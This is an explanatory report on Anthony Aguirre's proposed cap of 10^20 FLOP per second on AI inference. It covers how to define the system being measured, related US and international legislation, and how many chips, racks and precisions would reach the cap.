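# How a 10^20 FLOP per second inference cap compares with real data center capacity

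## The proposed limit and the units it is written in

Some proposals for governing AI would directly limit how much arithmetic AI systems can perform. One of the most specific comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for a cap of 10^27 operations on the total computation behind anything an AI system produces, and a cap of 10^20 operations per second on the speed at which the system runs. Legislators already use thresholds for total computation, but a speed cap is unusual. How restrictive it would be depends on how much computing power real data centers have.

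### Operations, and operations per second

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The precision of a calculation is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Numbers with fewer bits are less exact but faster to process, and Aguirre notes that a chip's speed can vary by a factor of ten or more with precision and design. He therefore uses 16-bit operations as the standard unit and allows for conversion factors.

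FLOP measures a quantity, as liters measure water. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a rate, like the flow through a pipe. People often confuse the two, partly because many writers abbreviate them as "FLOPs" and "FLOPS". By Aguirre's comparison, if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to match the training of a leading model of early 2025. At that pace, they would need about 2,000 years to match one second of computing at 10^20 FLOP/s.

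Nearly all current AI is built on neural networks, which consist of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on a huge body of data and adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. Developers report the computation used in training as a total. For OpenAI's GPT-4, it was about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to estimates that Aguirre takes from the research group Epoch AI. Inference is the use of the trained network to produce outputs. It continues for as long as people use the model, so a rate usually describes it better than a total.

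Both kinds of work consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does thousands of those multiplications at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, became the standard chip in AI data centers during the boom that followed ChatGPT. Companies described their fleets by the number of H100s in them, and analysts kept using the unit after faster chips arrived. Epoch AI still converts other chips into "H100-equivalents". The H100 is also a convenient unit because its top speed at 16-bit precision is close to 10^15 FLOP/s.

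### What Aguirre proposed

*Keep the Future Human* proposes, in its chapter *How to not build AGI*, that every jurisdiction hosting AI systems impose hard limits on the total computation going into any output, "starting at" 10^27 FLOP, and on the rate of computation, starting at 10^20 FLOP/s. Both limits are "adjustable as appropriate". Operators would also have to report to a regulator the computation behind any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. At first they would send good-faith estimates every quarter, and later they would have to attach cryptographically attested figures to each output.

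The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* add an intermediate compute threshold, at least ten times lower than the caps. Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems, which would make them liable for harm even if they weren't negligent. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a system stays under the threshold.

| Level | Total computation | Rate | Consequence |
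|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | above 10^25 FLOP | above 10^18 FLOP/s | Operator reports to a regulator |
| Safe harbor | below 10^26 FLOP or less | below 10^19 FLOP/s or less | Developer can avoid strict liability |
| Hard limit | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | Prohibition above either figure |

In each row the total is ten million times the rate, so a system running at the maximum rate would use up the matching total in ten million seconds, or about 116 days.

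The appendixes define the rate as the computation needed to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For one model running steadily, that is roughly the speed of the whole cluster of chips serving it. For more complicated arrangements, the rate depends on what Aguirre calls the compute causal graph, the set of all computations that could have changed a given output.

The essay offers one conversion into hardware, in a footnote to the reporting threshold. "Very roughly", 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds to 1,000 H100s doing inference, or to 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which would cost about $5 million. The cap is a hundred times higher, so the same arithmetic gives 100,000 H100s, or 10,000 B200s at a cost of about $500 million. (The H100 and B200 figures assume different precisions, so they do not show that one chip is ten times as fast as the other.)

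### What the limits are for

Aguirre's caps are meant to prevent runaway superintelligence. The essay uses "superintelligence" only for systems more capable than an AI that could do essentially all human cognitive work at the level of top experts. The runaway would begin once AI systems matched human AI researchers and took over the work of improving AI. In Aguirre's summary, the caps stop AI "both from being too powerful and operating too quickly". Speed matters in this argument because an operator can add chips to make an AI system think faster or to run more copies of it, which no one can do with a human expert.

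Computation also has a practical advantage for a regulator. Software crosses borders freely, but only a few companies design advanced AI chips, one firm (TSMC) makes most of them, and one (ASML) builds the lithography machines used to make them. Aguirre argues that checking compliance would require only a handful of companies to cooperate. Each of their chips could carry a list of the chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of any cluster and so its speed. Clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.

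The essay's estimates of the computing speed needed to match a human are shaky. For producing text as fast as a person thinks, Aguirre gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, based on 560 trillion operations per token (the unit of text a model writes, about three quarters of a word) and seven tokens a second. The 560 trillion figure is probably a thousand times too high. A language model performs about two operations per token for each weight it uses, so that figure would imply 280 trillion weights, but the essay puts the largest models of the time in the trillions. The second estimate is based on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test, which competent people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. To match their speed, o3 would have had to run at about 10^20 FLOP/s, the same as the cap. Aguirre gives no derivation for the o3 estimate,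 which may contain the same error.

Aguirre concedes that a cap is "a somewhat blunt tool", because computation is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk. He also concedes that a cap is unlikely to prevent AGI (artificial general intelligence) powerful enough to disrupt society or create acute dangers unless it is quite low. He proposes governing those systems mainly through liability law and licensing.

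A fixed cap would also become outdated, because smaller clusters would reach it as chips improve, and the same number of operations would produce more capability as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and accepts that a limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems followed that trend. At that pace, 10^20 FLOP/s in December 2026 would be equivalent to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s in March 2025, when the essay appeared. Under the plan, an international agency could lower the limit in response, or raise it if developers found strong proofs of safety.

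### Why limit inference as well as training

A limit on training alone would leave a gap, because developers can also improve a model's answers by spending more computation on each one. The model can reason at greater length, or try a problem many times and select the best attempt. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out what this means for regulation a month before Aguirre's essay appeared. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, drew on earlier research to estimate that ten times more inference on a task often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the main phase of training. As a rule of thumb, with each quantity in powers of ten:

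effective scale = pre-training + 0.7 × increase in inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference might perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP, since the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. A regulator looking only at training would see a small model, a thousand times below Aguirre's first limit.

The exchange has limits. Extra inference helps most on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, or on tasks that take people a long time. Ord also pointed out that many techniques of early 2025 stopped improving with more computation past a certain point. But that point was already rising, as OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

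An older system shows how large the effect can be. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, combined a neural network with a search through possible moves. Without the search, the network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With it, the same network reached 5,185, far above any human player. DeepMind also used the search in training. The system played thousands of games against itself with the search on, the developers trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and the cycle repeated from a stronger starting point. Ord is unsure whether the method would carry over to language models, but thinks it would arguably amount to recursive self-improvement if it did. This is close to the runaway Aguirre fears, and most of its computation would be inference. Aguirre's total would cover such a process, since it includes the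 computation used to produce a model's training data.

Ord's argument supports some limit on inference more clearly than it supports a limit on the *rate*. In this argument, the total computation spent on a problem stands in for training, and a slower system can spend the same total by taking longer. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a system could spend 10^24 FLOP on one question in under three hours and match GPT-4's entire training computation in a little over two days. Only the 10^27 limit would eventually stop such efforts. The rate cap would delay them, which is the purpose if the concern is speed itself.

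Including inference in a threshold also raises a legal difficulty. A training threshold classifies a model as dangerous or harmless before anyone uses it, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone was using the model at the time. Ord expected such a rule to be harder to write. Aguirre's rate cap is a rule of this kind, because the same model could be lawful on one cluster and unlawful on a larger one.

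### The law in late 2026

Existing compute thresholds apply to training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared three regimes and found that none imposes obligations on inference. The EU AI Act, which is in force, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The US executive order of 2023 required reports above 10^26 FLOP until the government revoked it, and Britain's non-statutory code uses comparable figures. Ansari does not attribute the lack of inference obligations to a lack of tools. Of twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, fifteen already had some commercial technology behind them, although none would be adequate against a highly capable state.

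American legislators have also mostly based their thresholds on training compute. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), recent state laws and the draft Great American AI Act all define a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, uses the same threshold; Trahan has since revised the bill.

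The proposal closest to a speed limit is the SAFE AI Act, which concerns the development of AI. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) announced it on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a clause from the discussion draft that would let CAISI, a federal body, make companies set and obey bounds on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. Such a rule could slow the arrival of new models but would not restrict how fast a company runs a model it already has. Senator Adam Schiff's rival MONITOR Act would instead use licensing, requiring government approval before each release.

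Other bills of 2026 do reach models in operation, but by different measures:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. As described by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, it would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue, and generally to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop.
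- The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt the building and upgrading of data centers that develop or operate AI at scale. Its numerical test is electrical: more than 20 megawatts, together with high-power racks or liquid cooling.
- Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define the systems they would outlaw by what those systems can do. Their summary of the bill contains no figure for computation.

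Scher and co-authors (2025) published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They judged that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that the political will to do so did not exist. They also judged that advances in AI could weaken the treaty, and Aguirre expects much the same of the caps.

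Aguirre's number also appeared in a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, which defined a "covered data center" as a group of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The bill used the number to identify large sites, not to limit what an AI system could do inside them.

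## What counts as one AI system under the cap

Whether an operator exceeds a cap of 10^20 operations per second depends on which operations the regulator counts together. One person's chat with a language model uses a tiny fraction of that rate, but the whole service, running on the same chips with millions of people using the model at once, might exceed it. *Keep the Future Human* leaves the detailed accounting to a standards body, such as NIST in the United States, though its appendixes give starting definitions.

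### Causal graphs, Output Compute and the rate

The accounting begins with a single output of an AI model, such as one word of an answer. The output's compute causal graph is the set of all computations that could have changed it, including the arithmetic that produced the word, the training of the model, and the preparation of the training data. If another AI system wrote some of that data, its computation is included too, and the graph continues backwards in this way until it reaches a point where a person significantly changed the input. Operators must count an earlier computation unless they have a clear reason to believe that it had no effect.

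Output Compute is the total number of operations in the graph, and the 10^27 limit applies to it. In the examples in *Keep the Future Human*, the total for a distilled model, which learns from the outputs of a larger one, includes the training computation of both. Trial models that the developers trained and then discarded do not count, provided a human chose which one to keep. By implication, they would count if software made the choice.

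The cap of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to the Inference Compute Rate, which is the growth in Output Compute from one output to the next, divided by the time between them. If C₁ and C₂ are the Output Compute of two successive outputs, and t₁ and t₂ are the times at which they appear:

rate = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

When a model writes text, each token depends on all the tokens before it. C₁ is therefore the training computation plus the work on every token so far, and C₂ adds the work on one more token. The training computation is in both, so it cancels out. A model that took 10^27 FLOP to train has the same rate as one that took 10^25 FLOP, if both do the same amount of work per token at the same speed.

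The cancellation fails if the training computation changes between outputs. For a system that keeps training itself while it works, the new training counts toward the rate, which suits a rule meant to prevent runaway self-improvement. The formula works less well when a user pastes in an unedited answer from another company's model, because that model's training then joins the causal graph. If that training took 10^25 FLOP and the next token appears a fiftieth of a second later, the formula gives 5 × 10^26 FLOP/s, five million times the cap, although the chips are running as usual. Aguirre also describes the rate as "the compute used to produce the next output" divided by the interval, which suggests that only new computation should count, but a standard would have to make that explicit.

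The choice of time interval also causes problems. Suppose a cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s spends 1,000 seconds on two separate reports, with half its chips on each, and releases them a millisecond apart. The second report took 5 × 10^20 FLOP, and dividing that by the millisecond between releases gives a rate 5,000 times above the cap. An operator could also evade the cap by running a cluster at 10^21 FLOP/s for one minute and holding back the answer for nine more, which would bring the average down to exactly 10^20 FLOP/s. Averaging over a fixed period would solve the first problem, but the second would remain unless the period was short or the rule also limited the hardware's top speed.

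### From one conversation to a shared cluster

For ordinary use the definition gives a clear and very small number. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, which are the weights it uses for each token (in many large models, only a small part of the total). At about two operations per active parameter for each token, one conversation works out as follows:

- Work per token: 2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10^11 FLOP
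- At 50 tokens per second: 2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 FLOP/s
- Distance from the cap: 10^20 / 10^13 = 10 million

More elaborate setups use more compute. Aguirre describes a system in which one instance of a model proposes several solutions to a math problem, another checks each solution, and a third combines the results into an explanation. The computation in all three steps belongs to the causal graph of the final answer, including the work on rejected solutions, because a different result at any step could have changed that answer. With 1,000 proposals written in parallel, the rate would be about 10^16 FLOP/s, which is still 10,000 times below the cap.

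Tracing causal graphs would be laborious, so *Keep the Future Human* suggests using the cluster's total speed as a shortcut. This is accurate when the whole cluster works on one stream of output.

Commercial clusters rarely work that way, because serving many people at once makes better use of the chips. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports 2026 measurements of a Chinese open-weight model on a recent Nvidia chip. When each user received 50 tokens per second, each chip processed 1,779 tokens per second in total. Raising the speed to 200 tokens per second per user cut that total to 592. Operators therefore have a reason to run several conversations on each chip at once, even though each conversation runs more slowly.

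If a cluster serves 10,000 unrelated people with the model in the example, it performs 10^17 operations per second in total, of which each conversation uses 10^13. Treating the cluster's total as the rate of a single conversation overstates that rate by a factor of 10,000. The gap grows with larger clusters and more users.

The causal definition doesn't quite separate users who share chips. Servers process requests from different people together in batches, and the AI company Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how the size of the batch can affect each person's answer. Because computers round, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. A computer gets 0 for (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20, but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20). The software divides long sums among the parts of a chip differently for small and large batches, so the order of addition varies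 with the number of other users. The resulting differences can lead the model to choose another word.

One user's chat can affect another's output, even though no information about the conversation passes between them. If a stranger's chat had ended one token earlier, the batch would have been smaller, which can change the order of addition and therefore the rounding, so the output might have been different. That influence meets the definition, so taken literally, the causal graph of one chat would spread to every other chat on the same server. Thinking Machines describes software that keeps the order of addition fixed whatever the batch size, but it usually runs more slowly. It would be simpler for the standard to disregard influence through rounding.

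### Three readings of the limit

The proposal's wording allows at least three choices of what to measure: all the instances and other software that contribute to an output (the causally connected system), all the chips on one fast network (the cluster), or, most broadly, all copies of a model everywhere (the model).

The table shows how much the choice matters for a hypothetical provider. The provider runs the 100-billion-parameter model from the example in 20 million simultaneous conversations, divided equally among ten clusters. One cluster's 2 million conversations include one for each of the 10,000 agents in a customer's team, which exchange messages as they work. The table's rates are achieved rates, meaning the operations per second the chips actually do.

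| What the regulator examines | Per connected system | Per cluster | Per model, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single chat | 10^13 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^19, for the cluster it runs on | 2 × 10^20, for the model it uses |
| The team of 10,000 agents | 10^17 | 2 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^20 |
| The whole service | 10^17, for its largest system | 2 × 10^19 in each of ten clusters | 2 × 10^20 |

This provider exceeds the cap only if the cap applies to each model. If the provider moved everything into one cluster, it would also exceed a cap applied to each cluster, though users would notice no difference. If instead 15 million of the instances worked together on a single project across all ten sites, the connected system would run at 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s and exceed the cap, even though every cluster stayed well below it.

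#### The connected system

This reading has the best support in the text. *Keep the Future Human* calls for a limit on the inference that an "AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)" can perform, and the causal graph shows what is connected. The reading also fits the danger the cap is meant to address. Aguirre warns that superintelligent systems could form aggregates much larger and more effective than any group of people. A million copies would form such an aggregate if they were working on one problem, but not if they were answering unrelated questions about recipes and tax forms.

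The best-known team of agents so far was probably far below the cap. In September 2026 an AI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to "an internal OpenAI system", and TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest...* (2026) reports that a team of 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. If every agent contributed to the result, and each ran like the model in the example, the system would have run at 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the cap, and used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in total. The real model may well have been larger or faster, but its size multiplied by its speed would have to be 1,000 times greater for the team to reach the cap.

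The drawback is that a regulator would have to know which instances influence one another. A customer could spread a team of agents over thousands of accounts to make them look like unrelated users, a tactic Ansari lists among the threats to any control on inference. Detecting this would require monitoring traffic between accounts, and Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. People can also connect systems by accident, since two chats formally count as one system when someone copies an answer unchanged from one into the other.

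#### The cluster

Cluster speed is much easier to check. An inspector can count the chips, look up their speed and see how they are wired together, without reading anyone's conversations. *Keep the Future Human* relies on this advantage when it promises that oversight could be limited to telemetry, with no access to data or models. Its enforcement plan also focuses mostly on clusters, since each chip would have a built-in list of the chips it may connect to.

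A cluster limit would also cover most systems indirectly, since a system that stays inside one cluster can't run faster than the cluster does. But the rule would forbid large clusters even when their users are unrelated. A defender could reply that the operator of such a cluster might switch all of it to one task at short notice, and that limiting capacity, unlike limiting current use, prevents this.

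A regulator measuring clusters would still have to choose between the chips' peak rate, the fastest they could run, and the rate they actually achieve. Aguirre's conversion of 10^18 FLOP/s into 1,000 H100s implies the peak rate, since it matches the H100's top 16-bit speed. The choice could determine whether a cluster reaches the cap. If the chips in the invented provider's clusters achieved a fifth of their peak rate, each cluster's peak would be 10^20 FLOP/s, exactly the cap.

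#### The model and all its copies

The case for counting every copy of a model comes mainly from a table of risk tiers in Appendix D of *Keep the Future Human*. The highest tier, which the plan would prohibit, covers "any model that also exceeds" 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in inference. The inference limit might apply to a model's total across all copies, or to the rate of a single series of its outputs, as in Appendix A. The word "also" might restrict the tier to models that already meet the conditions of the tier below, which is for AGI with high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but the essay's main text attaches no such condition to the cap.

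One argument for this reading is that copies of a model share the same abilities and could start to cooperate at any time, even if they do separate jobs today. A company that serves its model only from its own machines could also easily calculate the total from the number of tokens it processes. But under this reading, a model could reach the cap just by gaining users. A small translation model with 10 billion active parameters would reach it once 100 million people used it at the same time at 50 tokens per second each, even though it could do no more for any of them than before.

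Checking compliance with the cap becomes nearly impossible once several companies run the same model. Ansari points out that the developer of a model is often not the company that operates it. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, nobody has a record of all the copies. An operator with a few hundred chips could violate the cap because strangers were running the same model on their own chips. Regulators would also need to decide when two models are the same. Otherwise, a provider could divide its service among slightly different versions and count each one separately.

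The connected-system reading is the most faithful to the proposal, but the cluster reading is the easiest to enforce. The cap could use both, with the connected system as the legal standard and the cluster's speed as an easy first test. An operator whose clusters were all below the cap would then need to show only that no system spanned several of them.

### The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110

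The US government has used the figure of 10^20 operations per second before, and it chose the cluster. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, best known for its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model, had a second threshold for hardware. As printed in the Federal Register (2023), section 4.2(b) applied to any computing cluster that met three conditions:

- its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter";
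- they were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", so a chain of fast links was enough;
- its "theoretical maximum computing capacity" for AI training was 10^20 operations per second, on integers or floating-point numbers.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had. The order did not limit the cluster's size or use. The threshold was based on theoretical capacity, so an idle cluster still counted in full. At a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold for reporting a model.

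The order did not specify the precision of the operations, so people can disagree about how many chips reach the threshold. The Commerce Department tried to settle some other questions in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule specified speeds "without sparsity", which excludes the higher figures that chipmakers advertise for calculations that skip zeros. It also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as in the example above, which gives two operations per parameter. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

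The proposed rule raised the minimum network speed to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the single-datacenter condition, so an operator could no longer have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between two neighboring sites with a fast connection. The rule was still a proposal when Executive Order 14148 revoked the original order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

A test of network speed makes sense for training, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data. It is less suitable for a cap on inference, because agents that cooperate by sending text need very little bandwidth. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, produces 200 bytes per second. Ten million such agents would together run at 10^20 FLOP/s, and if each sent everything it wrote to one other agent, the total traffic would be 16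 Gbit/s, less than a sixth of what the order required of the network in a single cluster. A team of agents large enough to reach Aguirre's cap could therefore work from dozens of data centers with ordinary connections between them, and neither version of the American definition would treat those data centers as one cluster.

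## Converting 10^20 FLOP per second into chips, racks and megawatts

Once a regulator has decided which machines count together, one division converts the cap into a number of chips:

chips = cap / (peak rate per chip × utilization)

The peak rate is the manufacturer's figure, and utilization is the fraction of it that the chip achieves in use. If the cap applies to peak rates, the calculation uses a utilization of 1. Manufacturers usually state speeds in petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s), or 10^15 operations per second, so the cap is 100,000 PFLOP/s.

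Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university computing service's description of the chip, lists 1.98 PFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.96 in 8-bit, and notes that both figures halve without "sparsity", a shortcut for skipping zeros. With the halved rates, and the cap counted at peak:

- 16-bit reading: 100,000 / 0.99 = about 101,000 H100s
- 8-bit reading: 100,000 / 1.98 = about 50,500 H100s

Both results are for the SXM version of the H100. The PCIe version is about a quarter slower, so a cap counted in 16-bit operations would allow 132,000 of them.

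### Precision

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number only 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process more of them per second. On many chips, halving the number of bits doubles the rate.

Sixteen values can be enough because neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding. Nvidia's 4-bit format also compensates for the rounding with scale factors. Each block of 16 numbers shares one multiplier, and the whole grid shares another. According to Nvidia, results are often within about 1% of the accuracy of 8-bit arithmetic, and the numbers take up little more than half the memory. A company can therefore run almost the same model on far fewer chips.

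A model does the same number of operations per token in 4-bit precision as in 16-bit. If the cap counts operations actually done, and counts them all equally, precision affects how many chips the operator needs but not how much text a system may produce. If the cap instead counts chips' peak rates, precision determines how much hardware is legal.

A single model can also use several precisions. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, uses 4-bit arithmetic for its weights and 8-bit arithmetic for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. It divides the number of operations at each precision by the chip's speed at that precision, then adds up the times. By the same method, a chip that does 10 PFLOP/s in 4-bit and 5 PFLOP/s in 8-bit would average 6.7 PFLOP/s if half its operations were at each precision, and 15,000 such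 chips would reach the cap.

Data Center Dynamics notes that the standard measure for scientific supercomputers is 64-bit arithmetic, so a system with 100 petaflops by that measure is more powerful than one with 100 petaflops in 8-bit. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, does 0.033 PFLOP/s in 64-bit. At that rate, the cap would allow 3 million Rubin chips, compared with 2,000 at the chip's highest advertised 4-bit rate.

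### Why "sparse" figures are higher

In Nvidia's sparsity scheme, a developer sets two of every four neighboring weights to zero, and the chip skips the multiplications by those zeros, finishing in about half the time. A model without this pattern of zeros runs no faster. The advertised rate includes the skipped operations. The Commerce Department's proposed rule used the dense rate, which excludes them.

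Manufacturers' specifications can mix dense and sparse rates. For a rack of 72 GB200 chips, Nvidia lists 720 PFLOP/s in both 4-bit and 8-bit, but the 4-bit figure is dense and the 8-bit figure is sparse. The dense 8-bit rate is 360, half the 4-bit rate. The listed 16-bit rate of 360 is also sparse, so the dense rate is 180. Nvidia lists a dense 16-bit rate of 288 for the newer Rubin rack. That is 60% faster than the GB200 rack's dense rate, although it looks slower next to the listed 360.

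Halving a chip's sparse rate doesn't always give its dense rate. A GB300 chip does 20 PFLOP/s in sparse 4-bit and 15 in dense 4-bit, and a Rubin chip does 50 and 35. A rule based on dense rates would therefore need manufacturers to publish them for every precision.

### Chips and racks at the cap

The table uses dense peak rates with utilization set to 1. The GB200 rates match SemiAnalysis' figures, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* confirms that the GB300 is faster than the GB200 only at 4-bit precision. "Chip" here means one GPU, though Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module with two. The three newer Nvidia products come in racks of 72 chips. Google connects its chips in cubes of 64, which the table counts as racks. An H100 rack is assumed to hold four eight-chip servers.

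| Chip | Dense PFLOP/s in 16 / 8 / 4 bits | At the cap, 16-bit | At the cap, 8-bit | At the cap, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 / 1.98 / none | 101,000 chips, 3,160 racks | 50,500 chips, 1,580 racks | – |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.5 / 5 / 10 | 40,000 chips, 556 racks | 20,000 chips, 278 racks | 10,000 chips, 139 racks |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 / 5 / 15 | 40,000 chips, 556 racks | 20,000 chips, 278 racks | 6,670 chips, 93 racks |
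| Google TPU7x | 2.31 / 4.61 / none listed | 43,300 chips, 678 racks | 21,700 chips, 339 racks | – |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4 / 17.5 / 35 | 25,000 chips, 348 racks | 5,710 chips, 80 racks | 2,860 chips, 40 racks |

For example, a GB200 rack has 72 chips that each do 10 PFLOP/s in 4-bit, for a total of 720 PFLOP/s, or 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per second. A cap of 10^20 FLOP per second therefore equals about 139 racks, or 10,000 chips.

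On Rubin, which Nvidia now lists as available, the rate more than quadruples between 16-bit and 8-bit operations instead of doubling. From the H100 to Rubin, the number of chips needed to reach the cap falls by a factor of four in 16-bit and almost nine in 8-bit. A cap counted in 16-bit operations would therefore have tightened more slowly as chips improved than one counted in 8-bit operations. It would also give chip designers a reason to favor low precision even more, since extra 8-bit or 4-bit speed would not count toward the cap.

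An 8-bit rule would have to specify floating-point operations. A GB300 rack does 720 quadrillion 8-bit floating-point operations per second (with sparsity), but Nvidia lists only 24 quadrillion per second for 8-bit integers, 30 times fewer.

TPU7x, also called Ironwood or TPUv7, is Google's newest generally available chip. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* describes pods of up to 9,216 connected chips, and a full pod reaches about 43% of the cap in 8-bit arithmetic. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes two successors that do 4-bit arithmetic directly, the TPU 8t at 12.6 PFLOP/s and the TPU 8i at 10.1 PFLOP/s. Reaching the cap would take about 7,900 TPU 8t chips or 9,900 TPU 8i chips. A full pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips would exceed the cap by a fifth, but Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both chips as "coming soon" in mid-November 2026.

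### Aguirre's two conversions

The footnote in *Keep the Future Human* that converts 10^18 FLOP/s into 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s mixes two precisions (the B200 has nearly the same processor as the GB200):

- 10^18 / 1,000 = 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, close to its dense 16-bit rate
- 10^18 / 100 = 10^16 FLOP/s per B200, close to its dense 4-bit rate

The second figure also matches the B200's sparse 8-bit rate, but no single precision makes both of the footnote's figures correct. In 16-bit, the essay's standard unit, the footnote should equate 1,000 H100s with about 400 B200s. At the essay's price of $50,000 per B200, those would cost $20 million instead of $5 million.

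The inconsistency would affect which clusters need a governor's permission to keep computing, since that requirement starts at 10^18 FLOP/s. In 4-bit, a single GB300 rack exceeds that threshold, and a single Rubin rack reaches two and a half times the threshold. In 16-bit, exceeding it takes six GB300 racks or four Rubin racks.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that such technical ambiguities create loopholes in rules based on thresholds. If the cap does not specify a precision, an operator could pick one that puts its cluster below the cap. Outside analysts would have trouble checking that choice. When a developer has not disclosed the number format used in a training run, Epoch AI's researchers have to infer the most likely one to estimate the hardware's computing power.

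One solution is to weight operations by their bit length. US export controls use a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's dense peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits, and takes the highest result across precisions. For the H100 it is about 15,800 at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision. The February 2025 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* allows exports of up to 26.9 million points a year to one recipient, or about 1,700 H100s.

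On this scale, 10^20 16-bit operations per second would be 1.6 billion points, which would allow 101,000 H100s, 40,000 GB200s, 26,700 GB300s or 11,400 Rubin chips. Weighting works well for peak rates, because an operator gains nothing by choosing a different precision. It works less well for operations actually performed, because a 4-bit operation would count for a quarter of a 16-bit one. A company could then produce four times as much text under the cap by switching to 4 bits, with almost no loss of quality.

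### H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines a chip's H100-equivalent (H100e) as its peak dense 8-bit rate divided by that of the H100. A TPU7x, at 4.61 PFLOP/s, counts as 4.61 / 1.98 = 2.3 H100e. If a chip does not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses its 16-bit rate.

The cap is therefore 50,500 H100e if it counts 8-bit operations. If it counts 16-bit operations, it is 101,000 H100e for any chip that is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, which includes the H100, both Blackwell chips (GB200 and GB300) and the TPU7x. The 16-bit figure is higher for Rubin, because each chip counts as 8.8 H100e and it takes 25,000 of them to reach the cap in 16-bit, or about 221,000 H100e. As Rubin chips become more common, dividing a fleet's H100e by 101,000 will increasingly overstate its 16-bit speed.

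Epoch AI also cautions that chips with the same H100e can differ in memory and software, which affects how useful they are for a given job. The conversion is most accurate for training, which depends mainly on arithmetic speed.

### Peak rate and achieved rate

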